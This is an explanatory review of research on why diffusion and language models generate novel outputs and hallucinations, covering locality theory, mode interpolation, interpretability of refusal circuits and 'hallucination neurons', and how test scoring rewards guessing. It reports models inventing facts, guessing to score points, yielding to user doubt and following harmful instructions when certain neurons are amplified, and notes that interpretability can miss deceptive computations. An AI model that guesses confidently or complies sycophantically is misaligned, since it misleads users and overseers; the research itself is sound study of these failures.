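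Kamb and Ganguli tested the equations against two common convolutional designs, the ResNet and the U-Net. They trained them on four sets of small pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). They then gave the network and the equations the same starting noise and compared the results picture by picture. They fitted only the patch size, which shrinks during generation, to the trained networks.

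Their measure of agreement, r², is 1 when the prediction accounts for all the variation in the pixels. They report medians between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted design on each dataset. Their breakdown by design gives lower medians for some combinations of design and dataset, down to 0.89 for the U-Net on digits. These results are remarkable because many theories explain only roughly why a network generalises, while this one predicts the specific images a network will produce, such as a particular shirt.

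The faces were a partial exception, because the equations without equivariance predicted the U-Net's faces better, with a median of about 0.90. A U-Net can process the whole picture at once, so it can infer where each patch lies, and in this dataset eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places. The ResNet's output for a pixel, by contrast, depends on at most a 17 × 17 pixel area of the 32 × 32 picture.

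Kamb told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that once one imposes locality, creativity "was automatic". His results also support the claim that these small models do not intend to be creative. To intend to make a certain picture, a model would have to represent that picture as a goal, but at any one step no part of the ResNet's calculation uses the whole picture. The equations reproduce most of the ResNet's originality without any such representation.

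### Trousers with three legs

Image generators are known for drawing people with too many fingers or limbs. Kamb and Ganguli's networks made similar mistakes with clothing, including trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with more than one toe. The equations produced the same mistakes from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels across, so parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart may each turn into a trouser leg without any step in the calculation to check the total number of legs.

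This is strong evidence that one mechanism can produce both originality and error. Because the network generates distant patches independently, it can combine a collar and a sleeve that never appeared together, but it can also add a third sleeve. The theory has no separate process for mistakes. Kamb and Ganguli did not train on pictures of hands, though, so they are extrapolating from clothes when they explain extra fingers.

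Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trace extra fingers to a different limit. They define a hallucination as an output that has practically no chance of occurring in the real distribution the training data came from. This definition separates valid new pictures from invalid ones, but does not involve presenting a falsehood as fact. By this standard, the striped pictures are hallucinations if the source produces only solid black and solid white. If the source produces all kinds of patterns and the two solid pictures were an unlucky sample, many of the striped pictures are valid new examples, even though the generator would do exactly the same thing in both cases.

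Aithal and colleagues first trained a diffusion model on single numbers instead of pictures. They drew 50,000 training examples from three narrow clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model then generated 100 million numbers, some of which fell in the gaps between clusters, where there were no training examples. The researchers call this mode interpolation, a mode being a cluster. It became rarer when they used more training data, used more steps of noise removal, or moved two clusters further apart. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters in a grid, the model filled gaps only between nearest neighbours.

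The interpolation happens because the true score changes too abruptly for the network to copy. For clean data, the score is about −189 at 1.49, which pushes a number down towards the cluster at 1, and about +189 at 1.51, which pushes it up towards 2. The network learns a more gradual change, so its push is too weak around the middle and some numbers get stuck there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the true one, the interpolation disappeared.

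This true score belongs to the clusters themselves, which contain infinitely many valid numbers that the model never saw, whereas Kamb and Ganguli's ideal score belongs to a finite list of examples and so only produces copies. Locality can't be the explanation here, because a single number has no patches. So a network can go wrong because it takes in too small an area or because its output can't change sharply enough, and the same limits keep it from reproducing its training set exactly.

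The two causes are harder to tell apart in pictures. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images divided into three columns, in which a triangle could appear only in the left column, a square only in the middle and a pentagon only on the right. About 5% of the model's images contained the same shape twice. They attribute this to interpolation inside the network, because in a plot of its internal activity, images with two squares fell between images with one square in different positions. But a model that can place patches anywhere and has no mechanism for counting squares might make the same mistake. They also trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of human hands, and it produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. They offer mode interpolation only as a hypothesis for this, which seems appropriately cautious.

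Aithal and colleagues also found a way to detect many of a diffusion model's hallucinations. At each step, one can calculate which finished picture the network is heading for. This prediction settles towards the end for valid outputs but tends to keep changing for hallucinations. By discarding the least stable outputs, the researchers removed 95% of the hallucinations in the shapes experiment and kept 95% of the valid images. For hands, with about 130 images labelled by eye, the figures were 80% and 81%. Instability is a useful warning sign, but their claim that diffusion models "know" when they hallucinate is too strong, because the researchers had to calculate the instability themselves and the model's ordinary procedure for generating pictures doesn't use it.

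### Whether the limits come from the network or the data

Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, independently arrived at a similar account based on patches. But Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the training images rather than from convolution. They examined the best possible linear denoiser, in which each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. Nothing in this design favours nearby pixels, yet the best weights are local in much the same way as in deep networks, because neighbouring pixels in ordinary pictures are strongly correlated. On specialised datasets, the best weights have very different patterns. They used this finding to build equations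 that match a trained network's score better than earlier ones designed by hand.

If they are right, a network relies on small patches largely because its training data makes them informative. The training data would then explain some of the originality and error otherwise attributed to the modelling paradigm. Chakraborty and Masud named the modelling paradigm and the training data as two of their three causes.

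Levine and Weiss (2026) show in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that training data alone cannot explain what a model generates. They trained several slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times before enlarging it, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks the picture four times, which widens the area that affects each pixel, mostly copied its training pictures. A version that shrinks it only twice produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which carry different features of the picture through the network, made the faces blurry without changing the area that affects each pixel.

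Locality is not necessary for novelty either. Levine and Weiss also trained networks in which every pixel can affect every other, but all the information passes through a narrow layer. When the layer had 1,000 units, one for each training picture, the network reproduced the training pictures. With 500 or 100 units, it produced new faces with less detail. It seems that a network needs some limit to stop it from copying, and that only certain limits work well for faces.

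*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) recounts that separately trained diffusion models often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, even if they have different architectures or learned from non-overlapping parts of one dataset. This is difficult to reconcile with Levine and Weiss's results. The agreement may hold only for designs that work well and have plenty of data, whereas Levine and Weiss deliberately included poor designs and used only 1,000 pictures.

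The experiments with U-Nets also complicate the claim that creativity is a by-product. Originality is a by-product of training, since the training objective does not reward new faces and a network that satisfied it completely would produce none. But people also choose the architecture. The standard U-Net is presumably standard because it makes good new pictures, and if designers keep the networks that do this and discard those that copy or distort, they are selecting for originality.

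### Planned novelty in text

For language models, the best evidence about originality concerns the training objective more than the architecture. Some writing requires the author to settle the end before the beginning. In the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the last word connects spies with shoes, so whoever makes up the joke has to think of it first. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that next-token training is a poor way to learn this, and they tested the argument on four artificial tasks in which they could count original answers:

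- In Sibling Discovery, each "parent" in a hidden network of links has several "children". The model sees examples consisting of two children followed by their parent, and must produce new ones.
- In Triangle Discovery, it must name three points in a hidden network that are all linked to one another.
- In Circle Construction, it must write a jumbled list of links that form a closed loop when put in order. A list counts as new only if the jumbling is new.
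- Line Construction is the same, except that the links form a line with two ends.

The two discovery tasks are simple versions of what the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls combinational creativity, which combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The construction tasks represent exploratory creativity, which finds new patterns within a set of rules. A model's score is the number of different outputs that are correct and absent from the training data, divided by the total number of outputs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 600 are correct. If 400 of those appear in the training data and 50 of the other 200 are repeats, the model scores 150/1,000, or 0.15.

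In Sibling Discovery, an efficient method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. But in next-token training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, so when it predicts the parent, it already has both children and needs only to find the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Once the model has learned this shortcut, predicting the parent token no longer trains it to choose a parent in advance.

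A model that hasn't learned to plan has to learn directly which children are siblings. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so the model needs far more examples than one that has learned to plan.

Nagarajan and colleagues claim only that next-token training is an inefficient way to learn to plan, and they expect the disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows. Their claim is therefore compatible with Kalai and colleagues' conclusion that writing one token at a time is not the main cause of hallucination.

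One study compared ordinary training with training in which the model also had to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, without seeing the earlier ones, so it could not rely on them as a shortcut. This raised the scores of Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters, on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the discovery tasks. The method helped a much smaller model little or not at all. But a small diffusion model for text, which fills in all the tokens together over several steps, scored up to five times as high as an ordinary language model of about the same size.

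When ordinary training did badly, the main reason was usually that the model repeated its training examples, and less often that it produced nonsense. The shortcut leaves the model without a plan and makes copying more likely, whereas in the image experiments the network's limits prevented copying and so led to novelty. A model's failure to learn something therefore does not always make it more original.

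Nagarajan and colleagues also tried adding a string of random characters to the front of each training example, then giving the trained model new random strings. The model produced varied and original answers even when it always chose the most probable next token. The researchers don't know why this works, but they suggest that a random string at the start may help the model coordinate several choices in advance, whereas with ordinary sampling it makes each choice as it writes.

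An internal state that fixed "sneakers" as the punchline before the joke began, and steered the writing towards it, would be close to an intention. Nagarajan and colleagues' argument implies that next-token training encourages such states only weakly. It doesn't rule them out, and researchers have found evidence of planning inside some large language models. Nagarajan and colleagues used tiny tasks, and they describe the skills involved as necessary for creativity but far from sufficient. When they tried the more realistic task of summarising news articles, predicting several tokens at once made larger models' summaries only slightly more varied. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, or models trained further with rewards.

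### From small networks to large transformers

Large language models are transformers, and many recent image generators are too, or use the transformer's main component, attention. Attention lets the calculation at one position draw on any other position, so it removes the locality on which Kamb and Ganguli's theory depends. They nevertheless compared their equations with a U-Net that included attention, which someone else had trained on CIFAR10. Over 100 pictures, the median r² was about 0.77, against 0.48 for the ideal score, which only copies training pictures. Most commonly, the network's picture strongly resembled the predicted mosaic but contained a more coherent object, as if attention had cut a single animal or vehicle out of the mosaic.

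*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. Their mathematical analysis, which needs strong simplifying assumptions, suggests that attention makes each patch more consistent with related patches in the same image. They tested this on images of 4 × 4 pixels, divided into quarters. Each image followed one of three colour schemes, such as red with green and yellow with blue, and every quarter used one of that scheme's pairs. With attention, 64.03% of the generated images were consistent, compared with 10.88% without it and 5.38% for randomly chosen pairs.

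Attention therefore seems to reduce the kind of error that gives trousers a third leg. The experiment cannot show how attention affects originality, because the rules allow only 48 images (three schemes, with a choice of two pairs for each of four quarters). The training set had 2,048 examples, so it almost certainly included every valid image, and any consistent image the model generated was a copy of one of them.

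In a later conference talk, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb reports that the theory also predicts the output of more powerful diffusion models early in their training. This would make sense if such models learn local patterns first and long-range ones later, but it doesn't explain the finished models. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, use methods from physics to describe how distant parts of a picture become related as the noise disappears. They too assume a convolutional network, and test their predictions on a toy example and handwritten digits. None of this work predicts the individual pictures that a large text-to-image transformer produces.

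A model makes something new only if some limit keeps it from matching its training examples exactly. This general principle is likely to carry over to language models better than the patches do, since a language model that reduced its penalty on a fixed set of training texts as far as possible would also recite them. But attention gives a language model access to all the earlier text in its input, so locality is not an obvious candidate for the limit. A shortage of capacity, like the narrow layer in Levine and Weiss's networks, seems more likely.

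## Learned parameters and the decision to answer

The training data and objective explain why a language model produces falsehoods at all, but whether it invents an answer to a particular question or declines depends on how its trained parameters process that question. Researchers have begun to trace this process inside particular models and have found an internal signal of whether the model recognises a name. The signal is a useful but sometimes misleading guide to whether the model can answer a question about that name.

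### Finding features and testing them

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which every layer revises. Neurons, the units that do much of this revising, usually respond to several unrelated things, so examining them one at a time reveals little. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

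Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activity at a token, x, as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a pattern from a large dictionary, each a is the strength of that pattern at this token, and b is a constant. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the number of patterns in use, so most strengths are zero at any one token. The patterns are unlabelled, so researchers work out what each one represents from the text that activates it.

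Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked Gemma 2, Google's openly available model, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. To avoid features that worked only for, say, basketball players, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and chose the top ones. One of the chosen features responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

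A feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it. To test whether it does cause it, researchers change the feature while the model is running and see whether the output changes. They strengthen the feature by adding αd, a multiple of its pattern d, to the activation vector x, and weaken it by subtracting αd. They can also adjust the parameters so that no part of the network can produce the pattern.

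Ferrando and colleagues tried this on 100 questions about unknown names, using the chat version of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. The unmodified model declined some of the questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them, and removing that feature's pattern made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The changes were about twice the size of the model's whole activity in the layers concerned, so the results show what the features can do when altered strongly, but not how much they affect the model in normal use.

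The unknown-name feature also seems to interfere with recall. When Gemma retrieves a fact, some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, first gather a name at its last token. Later heads then extract facts from that token. Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads attend more to familiar names, and that strengthening the unknown-name feature reduces their attention even to those names.

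The sparse autoencoders had learned their patterns from the base model, the version before post-training, yet the patterns controlled refusals in the chat model. So pretraining seems to produce the ability to recognise names, and post-training seems to connect that ability to declining. It makes sense that pretraining would produce it, because a model predicts text better if it can distinguish famous people from strangers. It should spread its probability over many possible facts only when the person is a stranger.

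### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model their company, Anthropic, released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons, and calculated which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated the resulting diagram of influences as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

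One of the prompts used the name Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognise. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the usual chat format, the model continued with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the chat, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also pushed it towards declining, and they seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

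The model has features specific to Michael Jordan. These activate features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Because the model declines unless there is some sign that it can answer, it doesn't have to detect ignorance directly.

This arrangement fails when the sign is misleading. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher in their own group, the model declined. Several of the features that had signalled a known answer for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson.

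The interventions mostly agreed with this account:

| Question | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Activate "known answer" features | It names a seemingly random sport, once chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress "known answer" features | It sometimes gives replies such as "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Activate "unknown name" features | It still does not decline |
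| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | It invents an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | It eventually declines |

The third result was unexpected, and Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by much more than they normally vary. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Still, the Karpathy case is persuasive, because the features that made the model hallucinate about Batson when the researchers activated them were already active when it hallucinated about Karpathy without intervention.

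It may also help to explain invented references, which fit poorly with Kalai and colleagues' theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data. An author's name can be familiar enough to suppress the default even if the model can't retrieve a title by that author. If this is a common cause, models should invent more papers for moderately famous researchers than for unknown ones. Lindsey and colleagues' single pair of names fits this prediction but is far too little evidence to confirm it.

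### Holding the fact and still answering wrongly

The explanation based on familiar names applies most simply to facts the model lacks. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), separates errors due to missing knowledge from errors a model makes even though its parameters hold the right answer. They found that the second kind is common across models and datasets. They also found that different models hallucinate on different examples, so a detector works better when trained on the errors of the model it will monitor.

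The two kinds of error call for different remedies. If the fact is missing from the model's parameters, the model has to decline to answer or look it up. If the model has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it, it could in principle answer correctly without any new information.

*Inside-Out* (2025) uses one measure to compare how much factual knowledge models hold internally with how much they express. It finds that models consistently hold more than they express, though the gap varies. In the most extreme case, a model perfectly distinguished the right answer when measured internally, but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. Sampling more answers helps little in such cases. If the right answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, a thousand attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing it.

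The error about Karpathy could reflect either missing information or failed retrieval. Lindsey and colleagues attribute it to missing information, but Karpathy has written several widely cited papers, so the model may have stored one of their titles and failed to retrieve it. In that case, its familiarity with his name would have accurately reflected what it had stored without reliably predicting what it would produce.

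A model's internal activity can also indicate that its answer is likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that chat versions of Gemma had answered, rightly or wrongly, and examined the models' activity just before each answer began. One feature tended to be stronger before wrong answers. In ordinary text, this feature responds, for example, to a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. As an error detector, it had an AUROC of 0.73, which means it would score a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer about 73% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

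Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer in spite of such signals. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions for which they had removed a necessary document. For comparison they included questions that the models could answer. Just before the first token of each reply, they calculated a margin:

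Δ = z(best answering token) − z(best declining token)

Here z is the score that the network gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Declining tokens are those that begin a phrase such as "I don't know", and answering tokens are all the others. If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best declining one. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did.

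Δ distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But 27% of the unanswerable questions had a Δ of zero or more. This share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's attention heads and feed-forward layers, so Nguyen and colleagues could look for the parts responsible. They gave each part a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and trained the dials to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added a push on every dial towards 1, and in a separate run towards 0. The dials of parts that matter to the decision resist one of these pushes. These parts made up 2% to 12% of each network, with a median of 5.2%.

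They report a similar pattern in all ten models. Earlier layers increase the model's tendency to answer, and later layers reduce it, often by too little. A small separate network that read the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did, and wrongly declined 2.5 times less often. The parts therefore contain useful information about whether to answer, some of which is lost when the model sums them.

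Nguyen and colleagues call hallucination a failure of control rather than of knowledge. This is somewhat overstated, because Δ separates the two kinds of question only on average. A model may have had no usable signal that anything was wrong on some of the questions it wrongly answered. Their labels are also imprecise. As they acknowledge, the method sorts parts by how differently they affect answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they push towards answering overall. This may be one reason why amplifying the parts labelled as promoting abstention, even a thousandfold, barely reduced the number of wrongly answered questions.

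The study that found an early push towards answering and Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku both describe competing influences on the first words of a reply. In both, a hallucination occurs when the influences towards declining are too weak. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku declines by default, but even in their Batkin example, one pathway pushed towards naming a sport while another pushed towards declining. The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The studies also used different models and different kinds of questions, and an unanswerable question about a passage need not contain an unfamiliar name.

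### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons instead of features. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions a model always got right or always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the key words of its answer. They then trained a simple classifier to predict hallucinations from these contributions, with a penalty that forced it to ignore most neurons. The neurons it used to predict hallucination are the "H-Neurons".

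The classifiers used very few neurons, between 1 and 35 in every 100,000. In Gemma 3 4B, which has about 348,000 neurons of the relevant kind, this comes to about 35. On new trivia questions, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time. They also did fairly well on biomedical questions. Most did well on questions about things that do not exist, but the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right on only 43% of these. Classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons scored 56% to 68% on the trivia questions, so a good deal of the signal is available elsewhere in the network.

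Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying them generally made the models more compliant in four ways:

- They accepted false premises, for instance by describing the feathers of cats.
- They adopted false statements from a document in the prompt.
- They abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt.
- They followed harmful instructions that they should have refused.

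Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect, though in some models compliance rose and fell irregularly. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode a general tendency to satisfy requests, and that making up an answer is one form of it. They acknowledge that simply turning the neurons up or down does not control hallucination effectively.

They also argue that the neurons arise in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the finished models predicted errors better than chance in the corresponding base models, and post-training had changed these neurons' parameters less than those of most other neurons. These findings fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining alone leads to errors. But they show only that the neurons carry information about errors before post-training, not that they cause errors at that stage.

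Later work has found stronger evidence that such neurons can predict hallucinations than that they control them. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. As few as eight neurons detected errors on biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.97. But switching off nine neurons selected on trivia questions lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

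A fall in accuracy is surprising if the neurons cause hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers when they labelled their data, so if they scored this experiment the same way, some of the fall might be guesses that became refusals. Gao and colleagues had chosen how many neurons to select partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with those neurons suppressed, which would tend to exclude choices that hurt performance.

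Cavus and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Of the 22 neurons they examined in Gemma across three datasets, 19 were highly correlated with neurons outside the selection. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier trained to use few neurons picks one more or less arbitrarily. Slightly changing the sample of questions often changed which neurons were selected, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. The selected neurons are therefore better understood as samples from a larger pattern than as the place where hallucination happens.

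*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a similar gap for medical questions. Changing the selected neurons affected the models' output only 0.0042 more than changing random ones (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096), so the difference may be zero. Stronger changes did not reliably affect whether answers were correct.

Researchers also disagree about how general these neurons are. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors on six subjects in five models. The detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on, but only 0.56 on other subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature. But their subjects included judging the mood of financial news, making moral judgements and finding flaws in computer code. Wrong answers in these tasks are often not invented facts, so the detectors may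 have transferred poorly partly because they were detecting different kinds of error. When Cavus and colleagues moved a detector from trivia to biomedical questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.87.

Some methods detect hallucinations without singling out neurons. In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) measure how strongly a model's internal activity on the prompt is related to its activity on the answer, and treat a weak relationship as a possible sign of hallucination. Across six models, their method outperformed other methods that need only one answer and no training in almost all settings. Like the neuron detectors, it shows that an outside observer can use information in the network to detect hallucinations, but leaves open whether the network itself uses that information.

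### Explaining false answers without goals

In the Karpathy example, nothing in the traced mechanism aims at a false answer. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast responds to smoke, which usually accompanies a dangerous fire, and has no intent to mislead. Similarly, the model's features respond to a familiar name, which usually accompanies an available answer. To intend the hallucination, the model would also have to register that its answer was false or unsupported. The features that might have marked it as unsupported were largely suppressed, which is some evidence that the model did not intend this particular falsehood.

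The evidence is less clear when the model holds the right answer, or when its activity contains signs that the question has no answer. Part of what an intention to hallucinate would require may then be present. But in Nguyen and colleagues' account, a hallucination requires only that the sum of competing influences has the wrong sign. A signal that a question is unanswerable can be present but too weak to change the result.

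Gao and colleagues compare models that make up answers with people who lie to be liked. Their experiments show that certain neurons make a model more likely to give in to a request, but not that any of these neurons represent the user's approval as a goal. Training could produce a tendency to comply without such a goal, just as it produces a tendency to name a sport after "plays the sport of".

These explanations cover only small parts of a few networks. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their copy of the model reuses the original's attention patterns without explaining them, although attention is part of how Gemma recalls facts or fails to. Nguyen and colleagues measured the decision before the first word of the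 reply, so their account doesn't cover false details that appear partway through a long answer.

The network could also have a goal that these diagrams do not show. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss important computations, including deceptive ones. In about half of the poems they examined, the method did find features for a rhyming word that the model had not yet written and was steering towards, so at least some of what a language model writes depends on an internal representation of what comes later in the text.

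## Post-training, grading and sampling

Pretraining produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact. Developers can then train it to decline to answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do this by default. Yet finished chatbots still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, one of which was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues think such guesses persist largely because of how developers grade their models.

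### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A model that guesses a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point it could not earn by declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, declining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

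A penalty for mistakes changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, an answer with any chance of being right is worth giving. With L = 1 the answer must be more than 50% likely to be right, with L = 3 more than 75%, and with L = 9 more than 90%. A model that is 60% sure of a date should therefore give it when L is 1, for an average gain of 0.2 points, but not when L is 3, because it would lose 0.6 points on average.

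Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning a scoring rule, then added that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
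| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, the older o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also makes nearly four times as many mistakes. A penalty of 1 point per mistake would reverse the ranking, with average scores of about −0.56 for o4-mini and −0.05 for GPT-5-mini.

The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When it chose to answer, it was right about 43% of the time. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy across all questions rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra ones were right.

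Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might score 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, measures calibration separately from accuracy, but a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

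Test scores influence models because developers use them to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. If two versions of a model know the same amount, the one that guesses more will score higher. In OpenAI's announcement of the research, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Post-training would encourage guessing more directly if it automatically rewarded right answers and gave nothing for declining, because a model that didn't know an answer could then earn a reward only by guessing.

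The argument about incentives is convincing, but the evidence does not show how much hallucination those incentives cause. Kalai and colleagues tested finished models, and measuring the effect would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules. Developers can also resist the incentives, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the model before it.

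### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests use an "open rubric", stating in each question how they score mistakes. In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models with the SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice independently and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. This can catch guesses because a model that doesn't know a birthday, for example, will rarely produce the same date twice.

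The following results are for questions that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
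| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the mistakes for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered each model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, describing it as partial credit for declining. This creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. For example, with 75% credit for declining, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, as with a penalty of L = 3.

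Stating the rule improved the results even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46. The parameters were the same in both conditions, so some of the earlier mistakes were guesses that a sentence in the prompt could prevent. This agrees with the evidence from inside smaller networks that they do not fully use the information they contain about whether to answer.

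When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. A check that makes a model decline cannot improve its accuracy, so for the zero-penalty case Kalai and colleagues used a different prompt, which asked the model to choose the better of its two answers. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds because it compares one attempt with the better of two.

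The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but without the check all four still had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, which is worse than declining every question. At L = 3, answering is worthwhile only when an answer is more than 75% likely to be right, yet fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

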